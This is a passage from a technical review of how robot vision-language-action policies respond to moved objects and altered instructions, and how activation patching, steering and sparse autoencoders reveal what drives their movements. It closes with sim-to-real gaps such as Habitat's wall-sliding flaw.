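| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Reworded instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
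| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% |

Comparing the drops across rows doesn't reliably show which factors the policies rely on most, because a camera angle and a bowl's position have no common unit. A larger drop may only mean that the experimenter made a larger change. *RoboSeed* (2026) gives a similar warning about its LIBERO-Plus results, because the categories differ in difficulty.

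The layout row combines extra objects with moved targets. When Fei and colleagues tested these changes separately, extra objects barely affected five of the models, including π0, while moving the target lowered success considerably. Extra objects are as new to the policies as moved targets, so an unfamiliar-looking scene alone is less likely to explain the failures.

Policies have since improved on LIBERO-Plus. In October 2026, *ΔWAM* reported an overall success rate of 87.8%, about two points ahead of π0.5, although ΔWAM's method did not solve large rearrangements. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 had a success rate of 85.8% on LIBERO-Plus's changed layouts but only 31.7% on LIBERO-PRO's moved objects, averaged over three suites. Robustness to a changed layout therefore depends heavily on the kind of change and on how far things move.

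### How far the object moves

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of distance directly. In one set of scenes, they moved three LIBERO-Goal objects (a bowl, a packet of cream cheese and a wine bottle) to six new places each and left the old places empty. In another, they moved ten objects from LIBERO-Object. They counted an episode as a reach if the first object the gripper closed on was the requested one.

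| Distance moved | π0, Goal objects | π0.5, Goal objects | π0.5, Object suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 cm | 42.5% | 100% | 90% |
| 20 to 30 cm | 0% | 55% | 11% |
| Over 30 cm | 0% | 24% | 0% |

Testing at only one distance would have been misleading, because π0.5 appears to locate objects by sight at 15 cm but to have memorised their positions at 35 cm. It may use the instruction to move the arm to a familiar area and then use the cameras to correct its aim, which is the explanation Zhang and colleagues favour. They found that the parts of π0.5 that generate movements attended less to the target when the gripper was further from it, especially through the wrist camera.

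An object at the soup can's old position may also matter. When the researchers swapped the can with another object, which moved the can 17.9 cm, π0.5 reached the can in 42% of 50 episodes. When they moved only the can, by 17 cm, π0.5 reached it in nine out of ten episodes. The two tests put the can in different spots, so this is only weak evidence that an object at the old position attracts the arm.

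### The scene or the instruction

There are still two possible explanations if the policy returns to the old place. It may recognise the scene and repeat the task that goes with it, which Zhang and colleagues call a scene shortcut. Or it may associate the word "soup" with the place where the soup stood in training, which they call an instruction shortcut. A swap cannot distinguish these, because the policy would go to the same place in either case.

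Fei and colleagues' results suggested that the policies relied on the scene. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well as before on LIBERO-Object, and its success dropped significantly only on the suite of long tasks. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce instead of the soup in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the policies still tended to go for the soup. They had seemed to tolerate reworded instructions because they were ignoring the instructions.

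To separate the two shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues used the fact that every target in LIBERO-Object stands at one of two fixed places during training. They chose five scenes and requested an object that met two conditions. Its training place differed from the original target's, and in this scene it stood somewhere else again. Each explanation then predicts a different destination:

1. A policy with a scene shortcut goes to the original target.
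2. A policy with an instruction shortcut goes to the requested object's training place, where something else now stands.
3. A policy that finds the requested object by sight goes to the object.

They ran six models, including TurboVLA, which is built for speed, and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that generates its movements as tokens.

| Model | Episodes | Original target | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
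|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The first three models mostly follow the scene and the three π models mostly follow the instruction, but almost none of them go to the object. The π models' response to language would have counted in their favour on a test that checked only whether a new instruction changed the movement.

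In the swap test, the five models other than π0.5 closed their grippers at the old place in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the requested object. π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes and returned to the old place in 121. π0.5 thus behaves much like the second policy in the soup example, which ignores the move most of the time and follows it completely about one time in five.

Even the count of 42 reaches may be too high. In 14 of them, the swap had put the requested object at the suite's other training place, where the arm might have gone out of habit, so Zhang and colleagues also report a stricter count of 28 that excludes these episodes. The exclusion matters because π0.5 reached the cream cheese in all 50 episodes after a swap moved it 22 cm to the other training place, but in only 7 of 30 episodes when the researchers moved it 25 to 27 cm to three less familiar places.

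LIBERO-CF is another benchmark that gives LIBERO scenes alternative instructions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on it, π0.5 reached the requested object in 30.3% of episodes with spatial tasks, 7.4% of those with familiar objects, and 15.5% of those in a third set that asks for things such as a banana or a cola can.

### Ten scenes crossed with six targets

Jiang and colleagues crossed scenes with instructions more systematically. They took the ten scenes of LIBERO-Object, each with six objects, and requested each object in turn, for 60 combinations. They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict future images as well as actions. When the instruction named a new target, they recorded which object the arm made a committed attempt to approach or handle.

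| Model | Went for the new target | Went for the original target |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |

These policies do use language to some extent. In LIBERO-Object, replacing the objects in the instruction with random nouns only reduced π0.5's success rate on the original task from 98.2% to 96.6%, but a completely random sentence reduced it to 64.9%. In LIBERO-Goal, the success rate was 98.0% with the original instruction, 81.5% with random nouns and 11.7% with a random sentence. The Goal tasks share a scene, so the scene does not reveal which task to do, which is probably why the policy learned to rely more on the instruction there.

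The linear probes decoded the requested object from π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 almost perfectly, both before and after the models were fine-tuned on LIBERO, so fine-tuning had not erased the information about which object was requested. But the probes read the hidden states at the positions of the instruction's words, which include the object's name. High accuracy is therefore expected and doesn't show that the model has located the object in the image.

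Crossing also makes it possible to ask how the hidden states vary with scene and target. Jiang and colleagues reduced π0.5's hidden states to 12 patterns whose strengths vary across the 60 combinations, then measured how well scene and target labels predicted each pattern's strength. The contribution of the scene alone is

U(scene) = R²(scene and target) − R²(target)

which is the share of variance that the scene labels explain beyond what the target labels already do. The contribution of the target has the same form with the two labels exchanged. The correction is necessary because each scene contains only six of the suite's ten objects, so scene and target are not fully independent. After fine-tuning, every pattern depended more on the scene and less on the target, from the second layer onwards. This finding is more informative than the probes' accuracy, because the words themselves do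 not name the scene. It fits the behaviour, although Jiang and colleagues do not claim that the shift causes it.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree about whether the scene or the instruction dominates mostly because they tested different models. Fei and colleagues found their clearest evidence of ignored instructions in OpenVLA-OFT, which also followed the scene in all of Zhang and colleagues' episodes. Only Jiang and colleagues tested GR00T N1.7 and the world-action models.

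The conflict over π0.5 is harder to explain. Given a new instruction in an old scene, it went for the original target in 86.5% of Jiang and colleagues' trials but in only 18% of Zhang and colleagues' episodes. Part of the gap comes from the choice of targets. The distances that Zhang and colleagues list imply that five of the ten objects share one training place and the other five share another. If so, two of the five alternative targets in Jiang and colleagues' scenes have the same training place as the original target. For these two, an instruction shortcut also leads to the original target, so a score based on the object approached cannot distinguish it from a scene shortcut.

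This accounts for less than half of Jiang and colleagues' trials, so it cannot explain the whole 86.5%. The teams also scored trials differently, with one judging which object the arm tried to handle and the other recording where the gripper first closed. They may also have used different trained versions of π0.5. Running one version through both sets of scenes and scoring it both ways would resolve the matter.

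Reported success rates for π0.5 conflict too. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of 0.75% on LIBERO-PRO's new tasks in familiar scenes, averaged from Zhou and colleagues' results on four suites. Zhang and colleagues measured 29.6% on three of those suites. Even if π0.5 had failed every episode of the fourth, Zhang and colleagues' average across all four would be about 22%.

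Tang and colleagues' own model succeeded on 57.4% of the changed tasks, well above either figure for π0.5. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model, by reinforcement learning in LIBERO without demonstrations. It writes out its reasoning before choosing each new position for the gripper. Its success rate on the standard tasks was 74.4%, below π0.5's, so its success rate fell far less when the task changed. This model could also have used the pairing of scenes with tasks as a shortcut, but it evidently depended on it less. The two models differ in size, reasoning and training method, so the comparison doesn't show which of these made the difference.

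### What else changes when an object moves

Moving an object can make a task harder, since the object may end up partly hidden behind a bottle, further from the arm or at an angle that the gripper can't manage. In six of LIBERO-PRO's twenty Goal and Spatial tasks with moved objects, none of the ten methods that Zhang and colleagues compared ever succeeded. Yet π0.5 reached the right object in at least 60% of episodes in five of those six tasks, so failures on such tasks are poor evidence that an agent has memorised positions.

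The experimenter should therefore check that the changed task is still possible. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* ran π0.5 on all 1,648 changed tasks, watched the videos, and corrected or discarded the invalid tasks, over six rounds. For the Goal objects they had moved more than 30 cm, Zhang and colleagues instead added a push towards the object's true position to each of π0.5's movements and suppressed part of the instruction's influence. π0.5 then reached the object in 81% of episodes, up from 24%, so most of these objects were within the arm's range. Success rose only from 6% to 18%, which suggests that many of the tasks had become harder to finish.

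Moving an object also puts the policy in a situation unlike its training. A policy that normally relies on sight might fall back on habit when a scene looks odd, so the experiment would not show what the policy does in familiar scenes. Small moves reduce this risk but make the predictions of the competing rules harder to tell apart.

Moving something during the episode has a different advantage, which is that the changed episode and its unchanged twin are identical up to the moment of the change, including the agent's hidden states. Across the 17 policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, changes of various kinds during the episode lowered success by an average of 26.5 percentage points. The effect of timing depended on the type of change. When *LIBERO-Pro2.0* moved an object's destination, LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of episodes if the move came before the start and in 29.2% if it came midway. With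 camera changes, LingBot-VA succeeded in 6.3% of episodes if the change came before the start and in 60.8% if it came midway. A policy may have finished much of the task by the time the camera changes, so the early and midway tests are not equally demanding.

### The same behaviour from different hidden states

Even a well-controlled scene intervention shows only that something affects the agent's behavior, not which hidden state carries the information. Two agents can also fail in the same way for different reasons. For example, π0 and π0.5 both usually return to a moved object's old place. Zhang and colleagues measured attention from the object's name to the image patches showing the object in its new place. This attention was 6.4 times the image average in π0.5 but slightly below average in π0. Apparently, π0.5 locates the object but goes elsewhere, while π0 may not locate it at all.

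This also varies between objects. Jiang and colleagues illustrate misplaced attention in π0.5 with an example in which the instruction names the BBQ sauce but the attention stays on the tomato sauce. This example may not be typical, because the BBQ sauce was the only one of the five objects Zhang and colleagues checked in the swap test whose name did not favour the right object.

To test whether π0.5 uses what it locates, Zhang and colleagues combined the swap with a change inside the network. The instruction can affect the arm's movement by two routes. The action module can attend to the instruction directly, and it can also attend to image patches that have themselves attended to the instruction. They blocked each route by setting the relevant attention to zero, then counted where the gripper first closed in 200 episodes, using their stricter rule for reaches.

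| Blocked route | Reached the moved object | Closed at its old place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 |
| Through the image | 0 | 112 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 |

Without the route through the image, π0.5 never reached the moved object, so it does use the location it finds there. The direct route instead pulls the arm back to the object's old place. π0 never reached the object when either route was blocked, which fits its weak attention to the object. The routes are not perfectly separate, because the representations of the instruction's words already contain information from the image when the action module uses them.

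π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes in the original scenes when the direct route was blocked. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so a researcher who intervened on the network without moving anything in them would have concluded that the direct route hardly matters.

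## Changing hidden states while the agent acts

In most activation interventions on robot policies, researchers change the hidden state, leave the scene unchanged and observe what the arm does. Zhang and colleagues, for example, blocked one of π0.5's two routes from instruction to movement and judged the effect by where the gripper closed. Researchers used the same method on navigation agents in iSEE's ablations and in the memory transplants between blind agents.

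A simulator can restore the same starting state hundreds of times, so an experimenter can run an episode once without intervention and then once for each layer or strength of intervention. It also shows how each intervention affects the rest of the episode. A small change in one predicted movement may disappear after the next camera image, or it may send the gripper past the mug, and the prediction alone doesn't show which will happen. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ran more than 420,000 episodes with six policies. At one minute per episode, a physical arm working day and night would need almost ten months, and someone would have to reset the table between episodes.

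### Patching, injection and steering

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in its input, and each layer adds to that list. A position is a patch of the image, a word of the instruction or a part of the coming movement. Activation patching tests what the numbers at a chosen layer and position do:

1. Run the policy on one input, the donor, and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on a second input, the recipient.
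3. At the chosen layer and position, overwrite the recipient's hidden state with the donor's.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the predicted movement with the original one.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) measures the result as

E = (p − o) · (r − o) / |r − o|²

where o is the original path, p is the path after the patch, and r is the path the policy predicts when the instruction asks for the other object in the same scene. If r ends 20 cm to the right of o and the patch moves the end point 14 cm to the right, E for the end points is 0.7. A shift at right angles to that direction counts for nothing. Because flow matching starts from random noise, the study used the same noise in every run it compared.

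A patch changes a single prediction. Activation injection repeats the replacement throughout an episode. At each step t, for each chosen layer ℓ,

Hₜ(B, ℓ) ← Hₜ(A, ℓ)

where A is the recorded source episode and B is the destination episode now running. Steering needs no donor. The experimenter pushes the hidden state in a chosen direction, or holds chosen units at a fixed value, for as long as the policy acts.

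### Estimating patches from gradients

Exact patching needs a new run for every layer and position. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the computation that gives the slope of the output with respect to every hidden state:

estimated effect ≈ (a − a′) · slope at a′

Here a is the hidden state with the normal instruction, and a′ is the hidden state with an altered instruction. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from a′ to a. Suppose the error in the predicted movement were a², and a patch moved a from 0 to 3. The slope at 0 would be 0, so the estimated effect would be 0, but the true effect would be 9.

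Wulff and Cangelosi compared the estimates with exact patches in selected layers of two policies. The estimates closely matched the exact patches in GR00T N1.7 (correlation 0.946) but not in π0.5, where the correlation of 0.089 was indistinguishable from zero. The largest discrepancies in π0.5 came from instructions with reversed directions, such as "left" for "right". In four layers, the estimates for these instructions were close to zero where exact patching showed large effects. Excluding these instructions improved the agreement on which layers matter most, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

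Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the slope is a poor guide in early layers because the many later layers can make the relationship nonlinear. That doesn't explain why GR00T N1.7 is different, and the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show the cause. A map of important layers made with attribution patching therefore needs to be checked against exact patches in the same model. Both methods used 10,000 steps from recorded LIBERO demonstrations, without running any episodes, so a layer with a large effect on the predicted movement might still make no difference to whether the robot completes its task.

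### Steering speed and direction in OpenVLA

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered OpenVLA through individual neurons. Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward block, whose output is a weighted sum:

output = Σ fᵢ(x) · wᵢ

The weight fᵢ(x) is how active neuron i is for the input x, and wᵢ is the neuron's fixed list of numbers. Since wᵢ has the same format as the network's final hidden state, the researchers could find which words it makes more likely. For one neuron, these included "up", "coming" and "forth".

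They grouped neurons with similar words into clusters such as "fast", "slow" and "up". They steered the model by setting fᵢ to a constant for every neuron in a cluster and leaving the other neurons unchanged. Each cluster contained 10 or 20 of the model's roughly 352,000 neurons, and the constant ranged from 2 to 20. They tested each setting on ten long LIBERO tasks, running ten episodes per task with fixed random seeds.

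The gripper moved 27.7% further on average with the "fast" clusters than with the "slow" ones, and up to 148.5% further in some settings. The effect size ranged from about zero to 1.4 standard deviations. Comparing "fast" with "slow" doesn't show whether the "fast" clusters sped the arm up or the "slow" ones slowed it down. Comparing both with random clusters would have helped, but Häon and colleagues used random clusters only on a physical robot. They also measured displacement rather than success, so the faster arm may have been worse at its task.

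Clusters for "up" moved the gripper by an average of 0.086, in the simulator's units, when they came from the later half of the network, compared with 0.007 for the earlier half and 0.098 for the whole network. The researchers measured this movement along the y axis, but simulated robot scenes normally use z for height, so it is not clear that the arm went up. They warn that a cluster chosen by its words can mix different behaviours, such as "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's meaning can shift between tasks and models.

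### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron may be the wrong unit to steer. As *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains, a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes parts of many quantities. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo the mixing. Its encoder turns a hidden state x into a longer list of numbers z, almost all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

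x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each direction dᵢ is called a feature, and zᵢ is its strength in x. Training minimises the difference between x and its reconstruction while keeping few features active; Grant and colleagues allowed 64 at a time. A hidden state in π0.5's action expert has 1,024 numbers per position, and their autoencoders for it had up to eight times as many features. An experimenter can look for scenes that activate a feature, then change its strength and see what the arm does.

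Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructs hidden states. Grant and colleagues added a stricter test by having the policy act with the reconstructions in place of its hidden states. They trained some autoencoders on each position separately and others on the average over all positions in the coming movement.

| Policy | Success, unmodified | Positions kept separate | Positions averaged |
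|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

The averaged autoencoders for π0.5 captured more than 95% of the variance in their training data, but the policy almost always failed when run with them. π0.5 predicts 50 movements at once, and averaging removes the differences between them. Success also depends on how the experimenter writes the autoencoder's output back into the model. In one test on OpenVLA-OFT, success rose from 0% to 73.3% when Grant and colleagues kept the original hidden state and added only the autoencoder's edit.

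Features do not map one-to-one onto causes. When Grant and colleagues removed a single feature, success was unaffected in 28% to 92% of the concept-task pairs they tested, depending on the policy. They think several features represent each concept. Some features they had labelled with a concept turned out to encode general movements.

### Injecting one task into another

In their main experiment, Grant and colleagues tested whether a policy's hidden states represent a task, such as "pick up the cup", or a particular movement. They used the five policies in the table and ACT, a small policy that takes no instructions. X-VLA has about a billion parameters. GR00T N1.5 is an earlier version of the GR00T model that Wulff and Cangelosi studied. Besides LIBERO, the full study used MetaWorld, a set of 50 tabletop tasks; SimplerEnv, which simulates two existing robots; and ALOHA, which has tasks for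 two arms.

One experiment on π0.5 recorded hidden states during a successful source episode, then started a different task in a different scene. At every step, it replaced the hidden states in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers with the recorded ones, for all 50 positions in the coming movement. The arm should look for a cup in the new scene if the hidden states represent "pick up the cup", and repeat the old movement if they represent a movement.

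To decide which had happened, the researchers compared the arm's commands with those from the source episode and from a normal episode of the destination task. They used the cosine, which is 1 for two commands in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles:

Δₜ = cos(injected, source) − cos(injected, destination)

A step with Δₜ between −0.05 and 0.05 is a tie. The override rate is the share of the remaining steps with Δₜ above 0.05. The formula counts steps, but the paper's confidence intervals are consistent with sample sizes counted in episodes, so the published rates are probably shares of episodes.

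Take an invented step and reduce each command to two numbers, movement to the right and movement forward:

| | Command | Cosine with injected command |
|---|---|---|
| Source | (1, 0) | 0.95 |
| Destination | (0, 1) | 0.32 |
| Injected | (0.9, 0.3) | |

Δₜ is 0.63, so the step counts as an override. At another step, both tasks might begin by moving the arm forward, with a source command of (0.1, 1) and a destination command of (0, 1). An injected command of (0.05, 1) has a cosine of about 0.999 with each. This is a tie, which the override rate excludes.

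| Policy | Destination task still succeeded | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0% | 96.4% |
| X-VLA | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| SmolVLA | 0.0% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.0% | 57.0% |

Injection at the point where the researchers applied it did not change ACT's commands, so the ACT result provides no evidence either way.

Any large disturbance might push a policy into some familiar movement, so as a control, Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's hidden states in the same two layers with random vectors of the same magnitude. The override rate was about chance level, at 50% in a first run of 50 episodes and 45.5% in a second run of 200, so the content of the injected states matters.

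They conclude that the injected states hold a "coordinate-bound motor program", a movement tied to absolute positions in the workspace. They think this explains why policies fail when someone moves an object.

### How the rates depend on the measure

When Grant and colleagues count ties, X-VLA's override rate falls from 99.8% to 39.5%, because 60% of its steps were ties. OpenVLA-OFT's rate falls from 96.4% to 77.9%. π0.5 had almost no ties, so its rate stays at 99.6%.

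GR00T N1.5's override rate falls from 57.0% to 6.7% when the researchers compare the gripper's velocity instead of the commands. Ties can't explain the drop, since they made up only 5.6% of the velocity data. The velocity figure omits 90 of the 270 episodes, but that can't explain the drop either. Even if all 90 came from LIBERO-Goal, where overrides were most common, the command-based rate for the other 180 would be about 43%.

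A command also includes rotation and gripper opening, so two commands can be similar because both keep the gripper open. Grant and colleagues' claim is about where the arm goes, so velocity is more relevant. By that measure, GR00T N1.5 rarely followed the source. It didn't complete the destination task either.

SmolVLA's 52.1% is an average of two interventions, injection into its action expert (78.6%) and injection into its vision-language model (25.6%). The first figure is the one to compare with π0.5's, but even that comparison is uneven. Because of how SmolVLA's code is structured, Grant and colleagues replaced only what part of each layer adds to the hidden state, leaving the contributions of earlier layers in place. They attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its two networks alternate, but a weaker intervention could produce the same result.

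For π0.5, the researchers also compared the shapes of whole paths, using a method that allows one path to run faster or slower than the other. On the shorter tasks, the arm tended to repeat the source movement. The injected path was closer to the source in 90.7% of LIBERO-Goal episodes and 86.4% of LIBERO-Spatial episodes. On the suite of long tasks, it was closer in only 45.8% of 24 episodes, which the researchers attributed to differences in path length.

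### Replaying a movement or choosing one

The method nearly guarantees the π0.5 result. After the last layer of the action expert, only a final conversion into movements remains, so overwriting that layer at every position leaves the current scene almost no way to influence the arm. When Grant and colleagues also reused the source episode's random noise, π0.5's output matched the source action exactly. Sending the recorded commands straight to the arm would have produced the same movement.

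The override rate can't distinguish a policy that looks for objects from one that has memorised where they stand. Even a policy that always found objects by sight would, by its last layers, have turned the cup's position into a movement towards the cup. Injecting those layers' activations while the policy acts in a new scene would send the arm to where the cup stood in the original scene, just as it did with π0.5.

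The random-direction control shows that the saved hidden states contain something specific to the source task. They must, because the policy computes the source movement from them, so the control doesn't help with this. Grant and colleagues also trained π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations and found that injection overrode the destination task in all 54 episodes each time. They take this as evidence that a shortage of data doesn't cause the binding, but replay would give the same result however the policy had learned.

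When the recorded steps were shuffled, the override rate in one set of 54 episodes was still 87.0%, compared with 100% in the original order. An arm that executes a task's steps in random order is unlikely to be carrying out a program for that task, so the measure seems to detect a general tendency towards the source movement.

The simulated runs also used fresh noise for each destination episode, which left an error in the commands:

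final command = source command + (new noise − old noise)

In two test draws, this error had magnitudes of 2.18 and 3.73, compared with 1.03 for the action itself. The researchers matched the noise in their later experiments on a physical UR10e arm.

The experiment also does not establish that the movements are tied to absolute coordinates. π0.5's commands in LIBERO are displacements, such as 2 cm to the left. If the arm starts in the same pose, replaying them takes it to the same place, whether the policy planned the movement relative to the room, the arm or the other objects. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that coordinates relative to the scene could also fit their results. They suggest moving the whole simulated world together to distinguish the two explanations, but they did not run this test. It could show how the policy chooses a movement only if the experimenter left the policy's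 hidden states unchanged.

Injecting at partial strength at least lets the current scene compete with the recording. Grant and colleagues mixed the two in the same layers of π0.5, with 35 episodes at each strength:

| Recorded share in the mixture | Followed the source | Completed the destination task |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 34 |
| 25% | 4 | 19 |
| 50% | 34 | 3 |
| 75% | 35 | 5 |
| 100% | 35 | 4 |

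The sudden change between 25% and 50% may occur simply because the arm follows whichever movement has the greater weight. The researchers mixed in the recording twice, once in each layer. If the layers just passed the mixture along, a 25% share in each would make the final hidden state about 44% recording, and a 50% share would make it 75%. The sudden change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the recording is unusually powerful.

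How policies behave without injection is better evidence of what they have memorised, and for π0.5 that evidence is mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 followed objects that were moved a short distance but often didn't follow those moved farther. A fixed set of memorised coordinates can't explain this pattern.

### Empty, negated and altered instructions

Grant and colleagues also changed the instruction without touching the hidden states. Their simplest test removed it:

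| Policy | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 91.0% → 55.0% | 92.6% → 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96.0% | 92.0% → 58.0% | 98.0% → 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60.0% | 98.0% → 48.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% → 70.0% | not reported | 97.0% → 0.0% |

Without an instruction, success rates fell furthest in LIBERO-Goal, where the tasks share a scene. This fits Jiang and colleagues' results for π0.5. In the other suites, the task is easier to infer from the scene. SmolVLA was an exception, failing all 500 LIBERO-Object episodes, although its success rate on MetaWorld's easy tasks fell only from 85% to 82%.

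π0.5 also pays little attention to some changes of meaning. When the researchers told it not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 episodes. A probe on the late layers of each policy that takes instructions could nevertheless tell the kinds of instruction apart with more than 99% accuracy, another case of information that a policy holds and doesn't use.

Injecting hidden states from π0.5's vision-language backbone into episodes with no instruction raised success on LIBERO-Goal from 6% to 80%. The injection may simply have restored the instruction, because the backbone processes words as well as images and the researchers had recorded those states with the correct instruction. The result is therefore weaker evidence that vision dominates than the researchers suggest.

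They also found that changing the object's name had no significant effect on the gripper's final position, and concluded that π0.5 doesn't use the name to decide where to go. In LIBERO-Object, though, every task ends at the basket, whichever object the arm picks up. Zhang and colleagues instead recorded where the gripper first closed, and found that the name usually did determine that position.

### Selecting a goal and producing a movement

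When Grant and colleagues injected hidden states from another task into SmolVLA's action expert, the arm reached for the wrong places. When they injected such states into the vision-language model, the arm tended to stall until time ran out. They propose that the vision-language model selects the goal and the action expert produces the movement.

In a better test of this, they edited an early layer so that the later layers could still process the current scene. They replaced the instruction with filler text of the same length, so that the policy had no goal, and then changed the hidden states at the filler positions. For π0.5, they used a single direction in layer 2 of the backbone, which was the average difference between the hidden states with the real instruction and those with the filler.

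| Edit to π0.5 | Chosen task completed, of 150 episodes |
|---|---|
| Filler words, no edit | 12 |
| Filler words, direction for the chosen task | 113 |
| Filler words, random direction | 6 |
| Filler words, edit for another task | 2 |
| Real instruction | 139 |

This is much stronger evidence than the injections, since the edit specifies only a goal and the policy must still generate the movement. Similar edits succeeded in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, although their form varied. In SmolVLA, using a single direction failed, and each word's position needed its own change. No edit worked in OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert.

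The researchers calculated each direction from episodes in the same scene, so the edit restores a task that the policy can already do there. They did not test whether the edit could override a competing instruction. They first tried layers 9 and 13, where the edit failed, and then found that it worked at layers 2 and 5. This suggests that π0.5 processes the instruction in its early layers.

### Which object, and where it is

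An experimenter can separate an object's identity from its location by swapping two objects between the donor and the recipient. For example, in the donor scene, the banana is on the left, the apple is on the right, and the instruction is to get the banana. In the recipient scene, the fruits are swapped and the instruction is to get the apple. Without a patch, the arm goes left in both scenes. Copying the banana's identity into the recipient should send the arm right, toward the banana's new position, while copying its location should leave the arm going left. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* describes more than 775,000 patches of this general kind in three policies: π0.5, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2.

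In early and middle layers, the hidden state at the noun determined which object the policy selected. In middle and late layers, hidden states at other text positions carried the location and could redirect the movement. π0.5 also kept location information at image-patch positions. The action expert got most of the relevant information from a few neighbouring layers. In MolmoBot, patching only the expert's connection to layer 24 gave an E of more than 0.5, and patching three connections around it gave almost 0.7.

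These patches used only the first step of each episode, so the researchers tested the result over whole episodes in a simulator. They trained versions of MolmoBot in which the action expert could read only certain layers, and ran 3,000 episodes with each:

| Layers the action expert can read | Average success |
|---|---|
| All 36 | 46.9% |
| 23 to 25, trained this way from the start | 46.7% |
| 24 only, adapted from the full model | 44.5% |
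| 12 only, adapted from the full model | 17.8% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both versions had the same amount of extra training. The patches had correctly identified a layer that the policy could rely on. But retraining could have moved information between layers, so the success rates alone don't show that the original model used layer 24 in the same way.

This account of the layers also explains the results of Grant and colleagues' injections without assuming that the policy memorised coordinates. Late hidden states contain a location that the policy has already worked out, so copying them into another scene copies the old location too. Editing the noun in an early layer should have a different effect, because the policy still has to find the new object.

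*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports such a test, comparing ordinary sparse autoencoders with a version in which each feature is a small group of directions. A group can represent a quantity that varies in several dimensions, such as the gripper's position, which an ordinary autoencoder tends to split among many features. Both were trained on about 52 million hidden states from 45,344 episodes, while Grant and colleagues had used 500,000 for each of their autoencoders.

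The instruction named one object, and a fixed edit to the features at the noun redirected the robot to another object for the whole episode. The objects and basket changed position in each of the 60 trials, so no single stored location could have worked in all of them. With grouped features, the robot targeted the new object in every trial and put it in the basket in 93.3% of them. With ordinary features, it targeted the new object in 88.3% of trials and put it in the basket in 75.0%. Each edit changed only two or three features on average.

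Editing where the policy perceived each object, or editing the target position in a late layer, could also redirect the first predicted movement, but the study did not test these edits over whole episodes. The noun stays in the same place in the input throughout an episode, but an object moves across the camera image as the arm approaches, so an edit to its perceived location would have to move with it.

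## How the simulator shapes what an agent learns

An agent trained in a simulator adapts to whatever it meets there, including the simulator's mistakes. The resulting sim-to-real gap in its behaviour and hidden states has four main sources:

| Source | Typical simulator | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Rendered surfaces, fixed lighting | Daylight, shadows, the camera's own colours |
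| Sensing | Exact distances and positions | Noise, glass and mirrors, drifting position estimates |
| Motion | The body jumps to the commanded place | Delay, inertia, slipping wheels |
| Physics | Simplified contact | Friction, bumps, objects that resist or tip over |

Motion here means how the body responds to a command in free space, and physics means what happens when it touches something.

Differences between a simulator and the real world matter for interpretation because a representation found in simulation may be an adaptation to the simulator. Suppose a simulator lets agents slide along walls, and some units in an agent's memory encode which way it is about to slide. A probe would decode the direction, and ablating the units would worsen the agent's performance, so the representation would pass the usual tests of whether it is present and used. But if the agent controlled a robot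 that stops when it hits a wall, the same units would encode a movement that never happens.

### Sliding along walls

Habitat let agents slide along walls, and agents learned to exploit this. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) discovered the problem in *Sim2Real Predictivity* while checking whether results in Habitat predict results on a robot. When an agent slid around a corner, Habitat measured the step as a straight line between the old and new positions, even if that line passed through the wall. An agent's path could therefore be measured as shorter than the shortest walkable path.

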